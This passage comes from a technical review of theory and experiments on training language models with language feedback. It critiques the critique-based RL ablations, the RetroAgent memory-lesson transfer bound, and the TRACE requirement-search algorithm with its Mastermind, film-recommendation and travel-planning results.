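| "Incorrect", with the final answer | 6.88% | 45.30% |
| Step by step | 55.37% | 47.08% |

The scores rise with the detail of the critique, as the theory suggests, but the dimension doesn't explain the individual results well. The word "incorrect" adds no information to a reward of 0, so feedback has the same dimension with or without it. Yet training with it raises the average by about two points. This gain must come from something else, such as the additional attempts or the way the method selects and weights them.

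The second kind of critique, which gives the correct final answer, is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Zhang and colleagues group it with the bare verdict because it doesn't reveal the steps. However, the reward in their experiments depends only on the final answer, so the critique names an action with the highest reward, and a learner that made full use of it would need one more attempt. The model solved only 6.88% of the failed problems with this critique, slightly fewer than when it was told only that it was wrong. A model can therefore get much less information from a critique than the critique contains. In the theory, the verifier accounts for that difference, but these experiments measure accuracy, not verifier losses.

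The step-by-step critiques in this comparison do much more than locate an error. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote them, and the published example outlines the correct method and gives the final answer, so it is closer to a demonstration than to an index of the first wrong step.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, starting from GRPO, which scored 41.18%. Removing a penalty for moving away from the original model added 1.5 points, language feedback added 0.6, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving more weight to unfamiliar but correct steps added 3.1. The last two act on revisions that wouldn't exist without critiques, so 0.6 understates the contribution of language. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques made performance worse, so their content matters too. None of these results measures how the number of attempts grows with L or n,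 which is what the dimension describes.

### RetroAgent

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, applies the same theory to agents that learn from their own notes. It trains a model that reviews each attempt at a task and writes down a lesson. On later tasks, the model retrieves lessons that came from similar tasks and have proved useful. Training also uses the visible task reward, plus a bonus when the agent judges that it has made more progress on a task than its past success rate would suggest.

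They define a *memory-conditioned transfer eluder dimension*, which replaces feedback with retrieved lessons and actions with whole strategies. They prove that if the lessons are informative enough, this dimension is at most the ordinary eluder dimension, after rescaling the loss and up to an approximation error. This theorem is the counterpart of Proposition 1 of Xu and colleagues.

The condition for "informative enough" is far too strong, however. For a strategy π, let Δ(π, η′) be the excess loss of η′ on the retrieved lessons. Zhang and colleagues require constants C and e such that, for every strategy and every pair of hypotheses,

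|r_η(π) − r_η′(π)|² ≤ C × Δ(π, η′) + e.

In the definition of discriminative feedback, η generates the feedback, so the excess on the right depends on both hypotheses. Here, the lessons have the same distribution whichever hypothesis is true. Let η′ be a hypothesis that fits the lessons best, so that its excess is 0. Every other hypothesis must then predict a reward within √e of the one η′ predicts, so any two hypotheses can differ by at most 2√e. With e = 0, all hypotheses agree on the reward of every strategy, so there is nothing to learn. With e = 0.01, they can differ by at most 0.2.

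One remedy is to require the inequality only when η is the true hypothesis and the lessons come from the true environment. The hypothesis that fits the lessons best must then be nearly right about the reward, but other hypotheses can be badly wrong as long as they fit the lessons poorly. The theorem would concern the dimension at the true hypothesis, and its proof would still have to handle lessons that depend on earlier attempts and on what the agent chose to write down.

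Zhang and colleagues tested RetroAgent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on household tasks, online shopping and two puzzles. These are the success rates for the version that also trains the model to review its attempts:

| Task | GRPO | RetroAgent |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 77.3% | 95.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.9% | 82.3% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 11.2% | 38.3% |
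| Minesweeper | 39.3% | 48.2% |

These are large gains in task success, but the agents see their reward. The comparison also adds both the lessons and the progress bonus at once. It supports the training method but gives no evidence about whether the lessons lower the dimension.

### Finding the requirements one by one

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (October 2026) keeps the reward hidden. Its algorithm, TRACE, looks for a user's hard requirements, such as that a film be from the 1990s, and uses a different complexity term. The user has k requirements out of h possible ones.

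TRACE starts with no requirements and adds them one at a time. To test a candidate, it generates several outputs that satisfy both the candidate and every requirement accepted so far. TRACE rejects the candidate if any comment contradicts this set of requirements, and otherwise accepts it. When a comment names a missing requirement, TRACE moves it to the front of the queue but still tests it, since TRACE may have misread the comment.

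The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final output meets all the user's requirements. It doesn't limit the regret of the outputs along the way. If TRACE can only detect contradictions, the number of tests is at most about

h × log(2k/δ).

If comments also name missing requirements, it is at most about

(64/p) × (k + log(4/δ)),

where p is the minimum probability that an informative comment reveals one. The second bound doesn't depend on h. Each test takes more outputs if contradictions are rare.

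To compare k with the measures for hidden rewards, suppose an output has reward 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and each failure produces a correct comment identifying a requirement it missed. An optimistic learner chooses an output that is correct under some hypothesis consistent with the comments so far, so the output meets every requirement already identified. The comment on the next failure must identify a new one, so the learner fails at most k times. With three positions, 20 options for each and comments that correct the first error, the limit is 3 failures, while the original transfer eluder dimension is 20² = 400. The factor 1/p accounts for comments that identify no missed requirement, and the repeated tests protect against misread comments.

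The second bound needs two strong assumptions: true requirements never appear to be contradicted, and every false candidate requirement excludes all the best outputs. Suppose a user doesn't care about balconies, but the best flat has one. "Has a balcony" is then a false requirement that still allows the best flat, so the bound doesn't apply.

A version of the code-breaking game Mastermind tests the complexity term directly. The code has three positions, so k = 3, and the number of colours determines h. The table gives the average number of candidates that TRACE tested over 100 runs:

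| Possible requirements h | Contradictions only | With named requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 6.8 |
| 45 | 45.4 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 50.8 | 18.1 |

Without names, the number of tests is close to h until the largest case, where TRACE succeeds in only 74% of runs. With names, TRACE needs far fewer tests and succeeds in 99% of runs in the largest case, but the number of tests still grows more than fourfold, although k stays the same. This growth is compatible with the theorem, whose bounds are loose. For δ = 0.05 and p = 1, the bounds are 288 tests without names at h = 60 and 473 tests with names at any h. By the bounds alone, names would start to help only at about h = 99, but in the experiment they already help at the smallest h.

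On a film recommendation task from LLF-Bench, TRACE succeeded in 73% of runs with at most 20 outputs and in 86% with at most 60. The best prompting methods given the same feedback reached 42% and 48%. When half of the named requirements were wrong, TRACE succeeded in 60% of runs at its usual budget, compared with 8% for a method that accepted them without testing.

A model can find all the requirements and still fail to meet them. On 50 travel-planning problems, TRACE with the small model Qwen3-4B found all the requirements in 84% of cases, but the final plan passed every check in 16%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86% and 90%.

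TRACE is also sensitive to errors in detecting contradictions. In the film task, when a language model replaced the rule-based detector, the share of runs with any successful output fell from 57% to 21% for the version without named requirements. If a detector wrongly objects to 1% of comments and each test uses 15 outputs, the chance that three true requirements all pass their first test is 64%. The language-model version of HELiX relies on a model to make a similar judgement about whether a hypothesis still fits the feedback.
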